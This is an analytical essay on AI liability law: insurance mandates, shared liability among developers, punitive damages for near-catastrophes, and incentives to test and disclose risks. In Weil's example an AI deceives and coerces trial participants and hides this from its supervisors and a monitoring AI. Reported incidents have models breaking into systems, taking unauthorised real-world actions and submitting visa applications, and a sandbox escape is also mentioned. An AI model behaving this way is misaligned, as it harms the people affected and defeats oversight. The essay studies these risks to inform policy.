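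Suppose an extra three months of testing would save a developer $100 million in expected liability. If its rivals don't wait, it would lose $300 million of business to them, so it skips the tests. If every developer tested for three months, none would lose business to the others and each would save the $100 million. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) quotes Elon Musk describing this pressure. He said he held back on humanoid robots and advanced AI until he decided that others would build them anyway.

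A different problem with safety research is that other developers can copy it. Suppose a new way to detect deceptive models costs $100 million to invent and would save each of five developers $40 million. The five would save $200 million in total, but any developer that paid for it alone would lose $60 million. Higher liability would help only if it raised the inventor's own saving above $100 million.

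Trout argues that developers spend too little on safety, citing reports that they rushed their tests for dangerous abilities and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling superhuman AI. In a survey, 70 per cent of machine learning researchers said that safety research should have a higher priority. This evidence fits his argument but doesn't establish how much developers ought to spend. Developers also work hard on hallucinations, which drive customers away, and this fits his argument too.

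Trout would require only the few developers at the frontier to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and insurers could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would not assess the risk independently. He opposes a broad mandate for smaller accidents, which is the part of the market his employer works in. He thinks it would spread insurers' attention over thousands of policies and change little.

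Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell $2 billion of this cover. They told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars, for a premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the amount insured, but he expects the market to fail much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual. If the developers refused, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover through a joint pool, at a higher price.

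A mutual could require every member to run the same tests, so none would lose business by running them. It could also pay for the $100 million detection method, because its members would share the full $200 million benefit. But it couldn't slow a foreign rival that never joined, and Trout accepts that it wouldn't pay for speculative research unrelated to its members' current products.

The $2 billion minimum is also small. In the table, a developer with $5 billion and another $2 billion of cover still chooses the basic regime. At that level, the premium matters much less than the mutual's power to inspect a developer and refuse to insure it. But the developers would own the mutual, and might not want it to be strict when they all had a model to release.

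A negligence rule could make this worse, because courts often judge a company by the usual practice of its industry. A mutual that discovered a better precaution might expose every member that hadn't adopted it to lawsuits. Trout concedes that a monopoly insurer might bring the worst developers up to the usual standard but have little interest in raising that standard. Strict liability would remove this conflict.

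### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes that if one AI developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to cover the rest. He calls this shared residual liability, and models it on the state funds through which American insurance companies pay the claims of a failed competitor. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which the government could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

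Suppose the developer with $5 billion causes the $200 billion catastrophe, and four rivals split the remaining $195 billion equally. Each owes almost $49 billion. The developer still loses only its $5 billion, so it still prefers the basic regime. But its rivals now have a strong reason to want it to adopt the comprehensive regime, which would cut its risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and each rival's expected bill by about $439 million. Switching would leave the developer only $145 million worse off, so any one of the rivals could pay it to switch and still save money.

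Each rival would prefer another to pay. With four, they can probably agree to split the cost. With 40, each would save only about $44 million, so none would pay the $145 million alone, and an agreement would be much harder to reach. Paying a careless company to improve also rewards it for having been careless. The rivals would do better with a mutual insurer that could charge such a company more or expel it. Friedman expects developers to form mutuals, as many large American law firms have done even though they compete for clients.

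The proposed shares, which are based on computing power or revenue, have the same weakness as crude cyber premiums. Testing its agents more carefully wouldn't lower a developer's share, so a careful developer would owe as much as a reckless one of the same size. Basing the shares on inspection results would solve this, but someone would have to do the inspections.

The rivals also have to be able to pay. A disaster bad enough to bankrupt one developer could scare customers and investors away from all developers, just when the rivals owed compensation. Friedman acknowledges that the rivals would owe nothing unless a court first held the original developer liable.

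The second layer of nuclear insurance is close to a real-world test of Trout's idea. From 1975, operators had to help pay for one another's accidents, but Trout points out that they didn't police one another effectively until after Three Mile Island. This may be because each reactor's share was only $5 million at first. The delay still suggests that companies can ignore a shared liability they seem unlikely to have to pay, and Trout thinks premiums paid in advance would be harder to ignore.

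AI developers might also find it harder than nuclear utilities did to watch one another. Most of those utilities were regional monopolies, so they could show visiting engineers around a plant without losing customers. A developer that let a rival inspect its unreleased model might give away its most valuable secrets. Independent inspectors who reported only on safety would reduce this problem, though the rivals would have to trust the inspectors' judgement.

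Shared liability could also give developers a reason to conceal problems from the public. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that the two companies settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners, who feared more bad publicity. AI developers that shared liability might likewise warn one another about a dangerous behaviour but agree not to tell the public.

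Cooperation between competitors can also break competition law. American courts usually judge it by weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would pass, but favors adding an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. The exemption could safely cover test methods, incident reports and safety tools. An agreement to delay new models is harder to judge, because it would relieve the pressure to race but also protect the developers' existing products from better ones. A regulator should therefore have to approve each delay.

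A compulsory mutual could also be used to keep newcomers out. If a start-up can't release a frontier model without insurance, and its established rivals own the only insurer, they can block the release by calling the model unsafe. The start-up would need a right to appeal to someone independent, or another place to buy cover, such as the joint pool that Trout proposes as a fallback.

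## Punitive damages for harms too large to compensate

Compulsory insurance makes a developer pay in advance for harm it couldn't afford, but Weil points out that some catastrophes would be too large for any policy to cover. If an AI system caused $1 trillion of damage, the victims might still bear most of it. Weil proposes charging the developer earlier, after a smaller accident that it can pay for. If it looks as if the accident could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked by the same conduct.

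Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human supervisors and the weaker AI system monitoring it. The drug makes 100 participants ill, costing each of them $100,000, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Split among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

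The system in this story had modest aims, and people found out what it had done. Weil argues that its developer couldn't have known beforehand that it would fail in such a limited way.

Weil set out the idea in January 2024, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The latest version of the paper, which Ramakrishnan cites as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is due to appear in the Oregon Law Review in 2027. Weil still proposed punitive damages, alongside strict liability and compulsory insurance, when he spoke at Harvard in February 2026, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

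### The formula

In a post called *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives the punitive damages for a single plaintiff as

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ).

- *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. The court would estimate it from what the developer knew, or should have known, when it trained or released the system.
- *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own compensation, and *C*ₜ is all the compensable harm the developer's conduct could be expected to cause.
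- *E*ₚ is an elasticity, which measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If they reduce it by only 10 per cent, *E*ₚ is 0.2.
- *E*ₐ is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Suppose *N* is $1 billion and the system does two kinds of harm, each costing $50 million. It deceives trial participants, with an elasticity of 1, and it miscalculates other patients' bills, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6, so the deceived participants share about $833 million and the overcharged patients about $167 million. Without the elasticities, each group would get $500 million.

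But the elasticities only divide the total. If both harms had an elasticity of 0.2, the developer would still owe $1 billion, and if the system did only one kind of harm, *E*ₚ and *E*ₐ would be equal and cancel out. So the formula doesn't reduce the damages when the small harm has little to do with the catastrophe. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the best precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large risk. A court would have to apply that condition separately.

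### How the award reaches $100 billion

Suppose releasing a model carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion. It also carries a 1 per cent chance of a related $100 million harm, for which a court could make the developer pay. To make the developer bear the catastrophe's whole expected loss, the court would have to add $100 billion in punitive damages, because there is only a 1 per cent chance that the developer will have to pay them. That is 1,000 times the compensation for the smaller harm.

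The formula can give either figure, depending on how the court interprets *C*ₜ. Weil defines it as the expected compensable harm, which here is 1 per cent of $100 million, or $1 million. That makes *C*ₚ/*C*ₜ 100 and the award $100 billion. But he also suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually caused, which makes *C*ₜ $100 million and the award $1 billion. Only the larger award achieves his aim. The $2 billion in his clinical trial example is enough only if the developer was almost certain to cause the smaller harm.

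Few developers could pay $100 billion, so the proposal also needs compulsory insurance. A developer with $5 billion of its own and $20 billion of cover would expect to pay 1 per cent of $25 billion, or $250 million, which is a quarter of the loss it should bear. Weil assumed in his paper that companies could insure against harms of up to $1 trillion, though he said on the AXRP episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that existing policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. He proposes that courts start with a low limit and let a developer raise it by showing that it can buy more cover.

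California, New York and some other states don't let insurers pay punitive damages, because the punishment is supposed to fall on the wrongdoer. A legislature in one of these states would have to change that rule to adopt Weil's scheme. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil 2026) accepts that ordinary insurance can't handle extreme AI risks and proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

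The awards become absurdly large for human extinction. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the lives of 8 billion people come to $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is worth $80 billion. If the related small harm had a 1 per cent chance of happening, the award for it would have to be $8 trillion.

### The older economic argument

Economists already had a reason for punitive damages that doesn't depend on how badly the defendant behaved. Polinsky and Shavell argued in 1998 that courts should multiply compensation by the inverse of the chance that the company is held liable, to make up for the injuries it never pays for.

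By this reasoning, the owner of a tanker that runs aground in full view of the coast should pay no punitive damages, however reckless the captain was, because everyone knows whom to sue. Weil would make an AI developer pay punitive damages even if every victim sued and won.

Both proposals aim to make the company expect to pay for all the harm it risks. But the inverse rule doesn't work for a catastrophe that destroys the courts or bankrupts the company many times over. The chance of collecting is close to zero, so the multiplier would be enormous, and the company couldn't pay the damages. Weil therefore has to attach the payment to an event other than the catastrophe. That makes his version harder to defend in court, since under Polinsky and Shavell's rule the company has at least done the harm it pays for. American courts haven't adopted their rule in general, and Weil told AXRP that nobody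 should expect them to adopt his any sooner.

### What American law allows

Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, which some AI cases might involve. Ramakrishnan thinks a plaintiff might well win punitive damages by proving that a developer released a model despite knowing of a highly significant risk that it would seriously misbehave. Most of the cases Weil has in mind wouldn't qualify, because he wants punitive damages even when the developer was merely negligent or, under strict liability, not at fault. Weil also finds no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened, and thinks courts couldn't change these rules for AI alone.

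The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits punitive damages. In 1996 the Supreme Court struck down a $2 million punitive award against BMW for selling a repainted car as new, where the buyer's loss was $4,000. In 2003 it rejected a $145 million punitive award against the insurer State Farm on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards far above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional. An award of 1,000 times compensation far exceeds that ratio.

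There are exceptions, and one looks promising for Weil because it counts potential harm. In 1993 the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, a ratio of 526 to 1, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions if it had worked. But in 2007, in a case that a smoker's widow brought against Philip Morris, the Court said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts and that juries may not punish a company for injuring people outside the case, who would include nearly everyone killed in an AI catastrophe.

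Weil answers that a state legislature could abolish the malice requirement, and that a clear statute would give companies the fair warning the Supreme Court cares about. This seems right about warning, but it doesn't address the Philip Morris problem. A legislature might do better to create a separate penalty payable to the state.

Weil has suggested putting a share of punitive damages into an AI safety fund. This could encourage plaintiffs and developers to settle at the fund's expense. If a plaintiff would keep only $5 million of a $20 million award, both she and the developer would be better off if she accepted $10 million to drop the case.

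### Who would estimate the risk

In the $100 billion example, suppose the plaintiff's expert estimates the chance of catastrophe at one in 1,000 and the developer's expert estimates it at one in a million. The second estimate gives an award of $100 million, the same as the compensation. The award would be a thousand times larger if the jury believed the plaintiff's expert instead.

Weil would have evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research list the ways the system could have caused a catastrophe. For each one, they would test how likely the system was to be capable of it, and how likely it was to try if it could. Multiplying these chances by the harm and adding the results would give a minimum for *N*, because the evaluators will have missed some possibilities. Both organisations now work inside AI companies by agreement, so a court would have to consider whether they are independent enough.

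He gives two replies to the objection that nobody can make such estimates well. First, any policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of how large the risk is, even if nobody writes it down. Second, a jury makes its estimate after a particular system has failed in a particular way, so it knows more than a regulator who has to write rules for every system beforehand.

The first reply is weaker than it sounds, because a regulator often doesn't need a precise probability. A precaution that costs $400,000 and halves the risk is worth requiring whether the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is one in 1,000 or one in a million. A jury, however, needs the probability itself to set damages. The second reply is better, though hindsight could distort the estimate. Weil says the accident can help evaluators decide which possibilities to examine, but shouldn't raise their estimate of how likely each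 one looked before the release. Jurors who have just heard from the victims would find that instruction hard to follow.

### How juries would behave

Weil isn't very worried about erratic juries. Developers respond to what they expect to pay, so awards can vary widely as long as they are about right on average. Judges can also overturn an award that no reasonable jury could have reached.

But this works only for a company that can pay the largest awards. Suppose the right award is $10 billion and juries are equally likely to give nothing or $20 billion. The average award is correct, but a company that can pay only $10 billion expects to pay $5 billion.

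Juries may also consistently set awards too low. Ramakrishnan notes that punitive awards depend on how outrageous the defendant's conduct seems. In the experiments reported in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, 2000), people set much the same punitive award whether the company had been likely or unlikely to get caught. Jurors who reason the same way probably wouldn't multiply an award by 100 to account for an accident having had only a 1 per cent chance of happening.

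The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a stricter formula to limit juries' discretion. It uses a fixed list of danger signs, such as whether the AI system was improving itself, and punitive damages rise with the number of signs the system showed. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary, that it gives every sign the same weight, and that many of the signs aren't simply present or absent. He would accept a fixed formula in a statute if someone found one that tracked the risk well and used quantities juries could estimate.

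### Whether smaller harms come first

The proposal depends on warning shots, Weil's term for compensable harms that reveal a risk of something much worse. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he explains that if a catastrophe would cost *n* times the most a company can insure, warning shots must be *n* times as likely as the catastrophe. In the example, the catastrophe has a 0.1 per cent chance and would cost $1 trillion, which is 40 times the $25 billion the developer can pay. Warning shots would therefore need a 4 per cent chance, but they have only 1 per cent. A lower chance may be enough if precautions are cheap, since a developer will take them even when it bears only part of the loss.

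Nobody knows how likely warning shots are. Weil expects some misaligned AI systems to reveal themselves early because they have narrow goals, don't mind getting caught, or try to seize power and fail. A more capable system might behave well until it could seize power successfully, leaving no earlier harm to sue over. California's suit against OpenAI includes more than 80 incidents, which suggests that today's agents give plenty of warning, but this is weak evidence about agents that are better at concealment.

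A warning shot also has to produce a successful claim for damages. The Hugging Face breach looks like a good candidate, but Hugging Face's chief executive didn't want to sue, negligence law may not cover the kind of losses the company suffered, and the advocacy group that did sue asked for an injunction. A chance of billions in punitive damages would make victims much more willing to sue, but it wouldn't help those with no valid claim.

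Weil points out that the accidents don't have to happen for damages to deter developers, as long as developers expect to pay if they do. Courts can't announce in advance how they will decide, so he wants legislatures to set the rule before the first serious case. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil concedes that liability can't control uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give a warning. He would let a regulator ask a court to block a system that poses such risks, or one with, say, a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction. He isn't optimistic that politicians would agree to this.

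### Preventing only the small harms

A developer facing huge awards for warning shots might work hard to eliminate the warning shots without reducing the larger danger. Weil acknowledges this risk. He answers that under the formula, as the small harm becomes rarer, *C*ₜ falls and each award rises to match, so a developer gains almost nothing unless it eliminates the harm entirely.

This is true for a developer that can pay any award. The table compares that developer with one that can pay at most $25 billion. It leaves out compensation and what each developer would lose in the catastrophe. The filter catches half of the small harms, and the containment work halves the chance of catastrophe.

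| Developer's choice | Chance of small harm | Chance of catastrophe | Award needed | Expected payment, unlimited funds | Expected payment, $25bn limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new precaution | 1% | 0.1% | $100bn | $1bn | $250m |
| Filter | 0.5% | 0.1% | $200bn | $1bn | $125m |
| Containment | 1% | 0.05% | $50bn | $500m | $250m |

The developer with unlimited funds saves $500 million through containment and nothing through the filter. The developer with limited funds saves $125 million by installing the filter but nothing by containing its agents, because even the reduced award is twice what it can pay. So for most real developers, the formula would reward the behaviour Weil wants to avoid. The filter would also remove half of the warnings that might have alerted everyone else to the danger.

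### Charging for the risk directly

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises several of these objections and adds that punitive damages would be an indirect and noisy signal, so a developer might not learn from them which risks to reduce. It proposes that the government insure developers against the uninsurable risks and charge each one a premium based on the risk it creates.

In the example, the developer would pay $1 billion for certain instead of facing a 1 per cent chance of owing $100 billion. It is much more likely to have $1 billion than $100 billion. Because it would pay whether or not there was a warning shot, it would gain nothing by suppressing one. Containment would save it $500 million if the government noticed the improvement.

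The premium would be hard to set because someone would have to do it before the system had failed. Weil makes the same objection to a tax on AI risk. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI systems of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and nobody can yet reliably measure that difference before release.

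## How liability affects testing and the disclosure of risks

Most of what anyone knows about the dangers of a new AI model comes from its developer, which has the model, the logs and many of the experts. Courts, insurers and regulators therefore depend on developers to look for problems and report what they find. Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages both testing and disclosure. He finds this especially troubling for AI because some of the worst risks, such as a misaligned model evading human control, are still poorly understood.

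### Why a developer might prefer not to know

If a company tests its product and finds a danger, a plaintiff can use the result to argue that the product caused her injury and that the company knew about the danger, which may entitle her to punitive damages. The company can cite its testing as a sign of reasonable care, but this defence is weak if the test found a problem that the company didn't fix. Liability can therefore discourage testing, just as Arlen argued that it can discourage employers from monitoring their staff, because monitoring can uncover wrongdoing for which the employer is liable.

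Ramakrishnan points out that makers of chemicals and cars face the same temptation, but regulators can order them to test or report. AI developers face much less pressure of this kind. California and New York require them to report some incidents, but neither state tells them which tests to run.

Liability can also influence how a developer releases a model. If a criminal carries out a cyberattack with a model on the developer's servers, the victim may be able to prove it from the logs. If the criminal downloads the model and runs it himself, the victim may never find out which model he used. Requiring victims to prove causation therefore gives developers a reason to offer models for download, which is the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, a developer might at least have to justify that choice to a jury.

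### Whether to run one test

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and could first test whether it deceives people when there is no sign that anyone is watching. The test costs $1 million and, for simplicity, always gives the right answer. There is a 20 per cent chance that the model is deceptive. If it is, releasing it carries a 10 per cent chance of an accident that does $1 billion of harm.

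If the developer skips the test, victims have little evidence of carelessness and win only 40 per cent of the time. The developer then expects to pay $8 million (20% × 10% × 40% × $1 billion).

The cost of running the test depends on whether the developer can correct the behaviour. Suppose retraining would remove the deception for $15 million. The developer pays $1 million for the test and has a 20 per cent chance of paying for retraining, for an average total of $4 million, so it runs the test.

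Now suppose nobody knows how to remove the deception. After a bad result, the developer can release the model anyway or hold it back. Victims who obtained the result would win 90 per cent of the time, and punitive damages might double the award, so a release would cost $180 million on average. The developer would hold the model back, because that would cost only $60 million in lost profit. Testing therefore costs $13 million on average, $5 million more than not testing, so the developer skips the test even though it would prevent $20 million of expected harm.

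If the developer had the test result, liability would make it act responsibly, so it avoids running the test. Real developers have other reasons to test. For example, their engineers are curious, and a deceptive model is a bad product. They can also choose a test they expect the model to pass. In its answer to the Raines' suit, OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly and that the model had passed. This doesn't mean the tests were easy, but a jury would struggle to tell an easy test from a demanding one.

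Under strict liability, the developer in this example would have to pay for every accident. Skipping the test would then cost it $20 million, so it would run the test. Ramakrishnan considers this only a partial solution, because victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and signs of blame would still increase the damages. If victims could prove causation only half the time without the test result, skipping the test would cost $10 million, and the developer would again skip it.

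### What lawsuits bring into the open

Lawsuits also reveal information. Before a US trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. Jacob and Shapira's *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* argues that negligence suits reveal more than strict liability suits, because the plaintiff has to show how and why the harm happened. Customers who learn that a company ignored warnings can switch to a competitor. In the 1990s, doctors' organisations in several countries lobbied to replace negligence with strict liability. Jacob and Shapira argue that they did so because doctors feared for their reputations more than they feared the damages.

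Lawsuits can reveal risks to the public even if nobody wins a verdict. In reporting that won a Pulitzer Prize in 2008, the *Chicago Tribune* used documents and testimony from settled lawsuits to show how dangerous certain cribs and car seats were.

In practice, the two rules differ less than this suggests. Plaintiffs in strict liability cases still look for signs of recklessness when they want punitive damages, and disputes over a product's design often depend on the manufacturer's choices. A count of accidents is also informative, but it takes time to build up. Ten crashes suggest that a driver is dangerous, whereas a negligence suit over the first might reveal that she was watching a film on her phone. Waiting for repeated accidents would be too dangerous in the case of AI catastrophes.

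Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would give plaintiffs less reason to investigate, since they could reach a jury without other evidence of carelessness. He expects them to investigate anyway, because juries award higher damages against companies that behaved badly. He also thinks it is unfair to make someone with a strong claim pay for an investigation mainly to inform the public.

The best evidence that lawsuits uncover dangers comes from car recalls. *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (Reynolds, 2017) found that plaintiffs' lawyers had helped start recalls through their own investigations. In a well-known example, Brooke Melton's parents sued General Motors (GM) after she died in a 2010 crash in her Chevrolet Cobalt. An engineer working for their lawyer found that the ignition switch in her car differed from a newer replacement, although both had the same part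 number. The older switch could slip and cut the power, which also disabled the airbags. GM began recalling about 2.6 million cars in February 2014, and its compensation fund eventually linked the fault to 124 deaths.

Some GM employees had known about problems with the switch for around a decade, and the lawsuit revealed the danger only after many people had died. GM had also settled confidentially with the Meltons months before the recall. *Fact Sheet*, from the Center for Justice & Democracy, a group that campaigns for the right to sue, warns that secret settlements and court orders can keep safety information hidden. The evidence from cars is also lopsided, because researchers can count the recalls that lawsuits led to but not the tests that companies avoided for fear of being sued.

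Several complaints against OpenAI describe disputes inside the company. The Raines allege that Sam Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, that this squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, and that he personally overruled staff who wanted more time. The complaint over Suzanne Adams's killing also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. OpenAI says its testing was thorough.

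The complaints show that plaintiffs have a strong incentive to look for evidence of carelessness. They are weaker evidence that lawsuits bring out new facts, because plaintiffs write a complaint before discovery begins. In July 2024, more than a year before the Raines sued, newspapers had already reported OpenAI's one-week test. Discovery could reveal much more, unless the companies settle first.

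### When lawyers run the investigation

Companies can also keep records of an investigation out of court. US law generally protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and this can cover experts the lawyer hires to help. It gives similar protection to documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A company that has suffered a cyberattack therefore often has a law firm hire the investigators.

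For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, about lawyers' role in cybersecurity investigations. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted their contact with the client's staff and limited who could read their conclusions. Some lawyers insisted on hiring investigators who barely knew the client's network. Law firms increasingly asked investigators not to write a final report, and often refused to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing.

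One investigator described working with a company lawyer who specialised in property and didn't understand the technical findings. Interviews can't establish how many later attacks these habits caused, but a company can hardly fix a weakness that its engineers never read about. An AI developer could handle an agent's escape from a sandbox the same way, and the team that trains the next model might then never learn why the agent escaped.

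Ramakrishnan favors negligence partly because he expects it to give a company's lawyers more influence, since they can tell managers that good testing offers some protection from ruinous claims. But the cyber investigations suggest that the same lawyers may also want the company to put less in writing.

Sharing information with a regulator carries legal risks too. The law firm Alston & Bird (2015) warned that lawsuits over recalls could make carmakers less open with the US road safety regulator. A court had ruled that GM kept its legal privilege when it gave the regulator information, but Alston & Bird feared other courts might disagree.

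Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting investigations of an attack whether or not a lawyer runs them, but requiring the company to disclose specific evidence and analysis. Engineers could then discuss the causes openly, while outsiders would still get the information they need to hold the company to account. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a structured technical report before settling a major claim. They cite a project that pooled data from malpractice claims and used it to develop safer medical practices, which helped reduce deaths sharply.

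### Anthropic's disclosures and the task force's demand

Some developers search for their own failures and publish them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The company found a fourth in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The first search had missed this case because it did not cover some tests with internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

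A developer gains less by avoiding a test if an outsider is likely to run it and publish the result. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and published its own report on 4 August. In nine of the institute's 43 test runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

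Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described more cases. Among other things, its models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The company said these cases had minimal real-world impact. It had briefed the White House and told the agencies involved, but didn't name them publicly, partly because the affected organisations asked it not to. A State Department official said that a model had submitted 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026).

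The White House's AI task force responded the same day by demanding immediate disclosure, which it called "not optional" without naming a penalty. It also told all AI companies to add safeguards, and told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the affected organisations and the public. The task force formally adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, giving it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. It discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, though one of its leaders will build a system for companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

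The demand leaves open whether "immediately" is counted from an incident or from its discovery. One visa application dated from May and the other 19 from August. Anthropic contacted the State Department on 8 October, about two weeks after it discovered the incidents in late September but five months after the first application. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company can avoid it by never searching its logs. The demand also offers no legal protection in return for reporting, so a candid report could help the victims' lawyers.

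Anthropic's openness is evidence against the most pessimistic version of Ramakrishnan's argument. But most of these incidents probably did too little damage to lead to large claims. A developer that discovered a danger it couldn't fix in a model worth billions would face a much harder choice about whether to disclose it.

### Rules that could make developers look

The table applies several possible rules to the earlier example, assuming nobody can remove the deception. Amounts are average costs in millions of dollars.

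| Rule | Developer's cost if it skips the test | Developer's cost if it tests | What the developer does | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, as in the example | 8 | 13 | Skips the test | 20 |
| The law requires the test | Not allowed | 13 | Tests, and holds back a deceptive model | 13 |
| Courts treat skipping the test as careless, so victims win 90% of cases | 18 | 13 | Tests, and holds back a deceptive model | 13 |
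| Courts can't see the result | 8 | 9 | Skips the test | 20 |
| Immunity for publishing the result | 8 | 1 | Tests, and releases the model anyway | 21 |
| Immunity unless the developer was reckless | 0 | 13 | Skips the test | 20 |

Compulsory testing works best in this example only because the test is perfect. In practice, someone would have to choose the tests and replace them as models learned to pass them.

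Compulsory incident reports cover only what the law counts as an incident. Under California's SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The visa applications would probably not have qualified, nor would a bad result in the example. Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents, similar to the US rules for cyberattacks on listed companies. Those companies must report an attack within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors.

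Protected reporting suits smaller failures that nobody has to disclose. Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations to NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless they caused an accident or committed a crime. Anonymity would be harder to maintain for AI because there are few frontier developers and an unusual incident might be easy to recognise.

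SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety who report catastrophic dangers, and it requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These rules make it riskier for a company to hide known dangers, because whistleblowers can reveal them. They help less when a company never runs a test, since an employee can report that managers refused to run it but not what it would have found.

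Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures add extra damages when a developer harms someone and fails to discover and disclose the incident, or to make reasonable efforts to do so. They could also penalise a developer that didn't hire independent investigators, and make its directors personally liable after a catastrophe. The failure to hire investigators is easier to prove, since a court can check whether the company hired any. But these penalties apply only after a victim wins a lawsuit, which is less likely if the developer has concealed the incident. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough without regulation.

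### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Some legislators would instead reward disclosure with protection from lawsuits. Whether this improves safety depends on who still has a reason to act on the disclosed information.

Senator Lummis's bill on professional advice, the RISE Act, makes the more defensible trade. Under the version she introduced in June 2025, a developer would gain protection from liability by publishing a description of its model and the instructions that govern it, and by telling professionals about the model's known limits. It would have 30 days to update these documents after discovering a significant new failure. A doctor would remain liable to her patients, so she would have a reason to read the documents and pay more for a safer model. Her willingness to pay more would restore some of the developer's incentive to make the model safer, provided that the documents are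 accurate and she can understand them. The bill would not create a similar incentive to protect strangers, because no professional chooses the model on their behalf.

An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage by showing that a state-approved private body had certified its model. California did not adopt the bill that year. Certification could encourage testing if the body set demanding standards and kept updating them. But developers would have little reason to do more than the certificate required, and a developer that found a new danger after certification might hesitate to report it for fear of losing its protection. Certifiers that competed for developers' business might also be lenient.

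Illinois's SB 3444, from 2026, offered developers the most protection in exchange for the lightest requirements. As introduced, it would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish safety and transparency reports and not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

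The exception for recklessness could give developers more reason to avoid testing. In the example, releasing a model after a bad test result would probably be reckless, while releasing it untested might not be. If the published reports didn't have to cover this test, the bill would cut the expected liability of a developer that skipped it from $8 million to nothing. Running the test would still cost $13 million. The developer would therefore save $13 million by skipping it, up from $5 million, and the accidents involved are those whose losses victims are least able to bear.

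A narrower offer would waive only punitive damages for a developer that published its results. Victims could still use a bad result to win compensation, which would cost the developer $90 million on average if it released the model, so it would hold the model back and lose $60 million instead. But the waiver wouldn't persuade the developer to run the test, because it fears having to give up the release. The law would still have to require the test or make skipping it more expensive.
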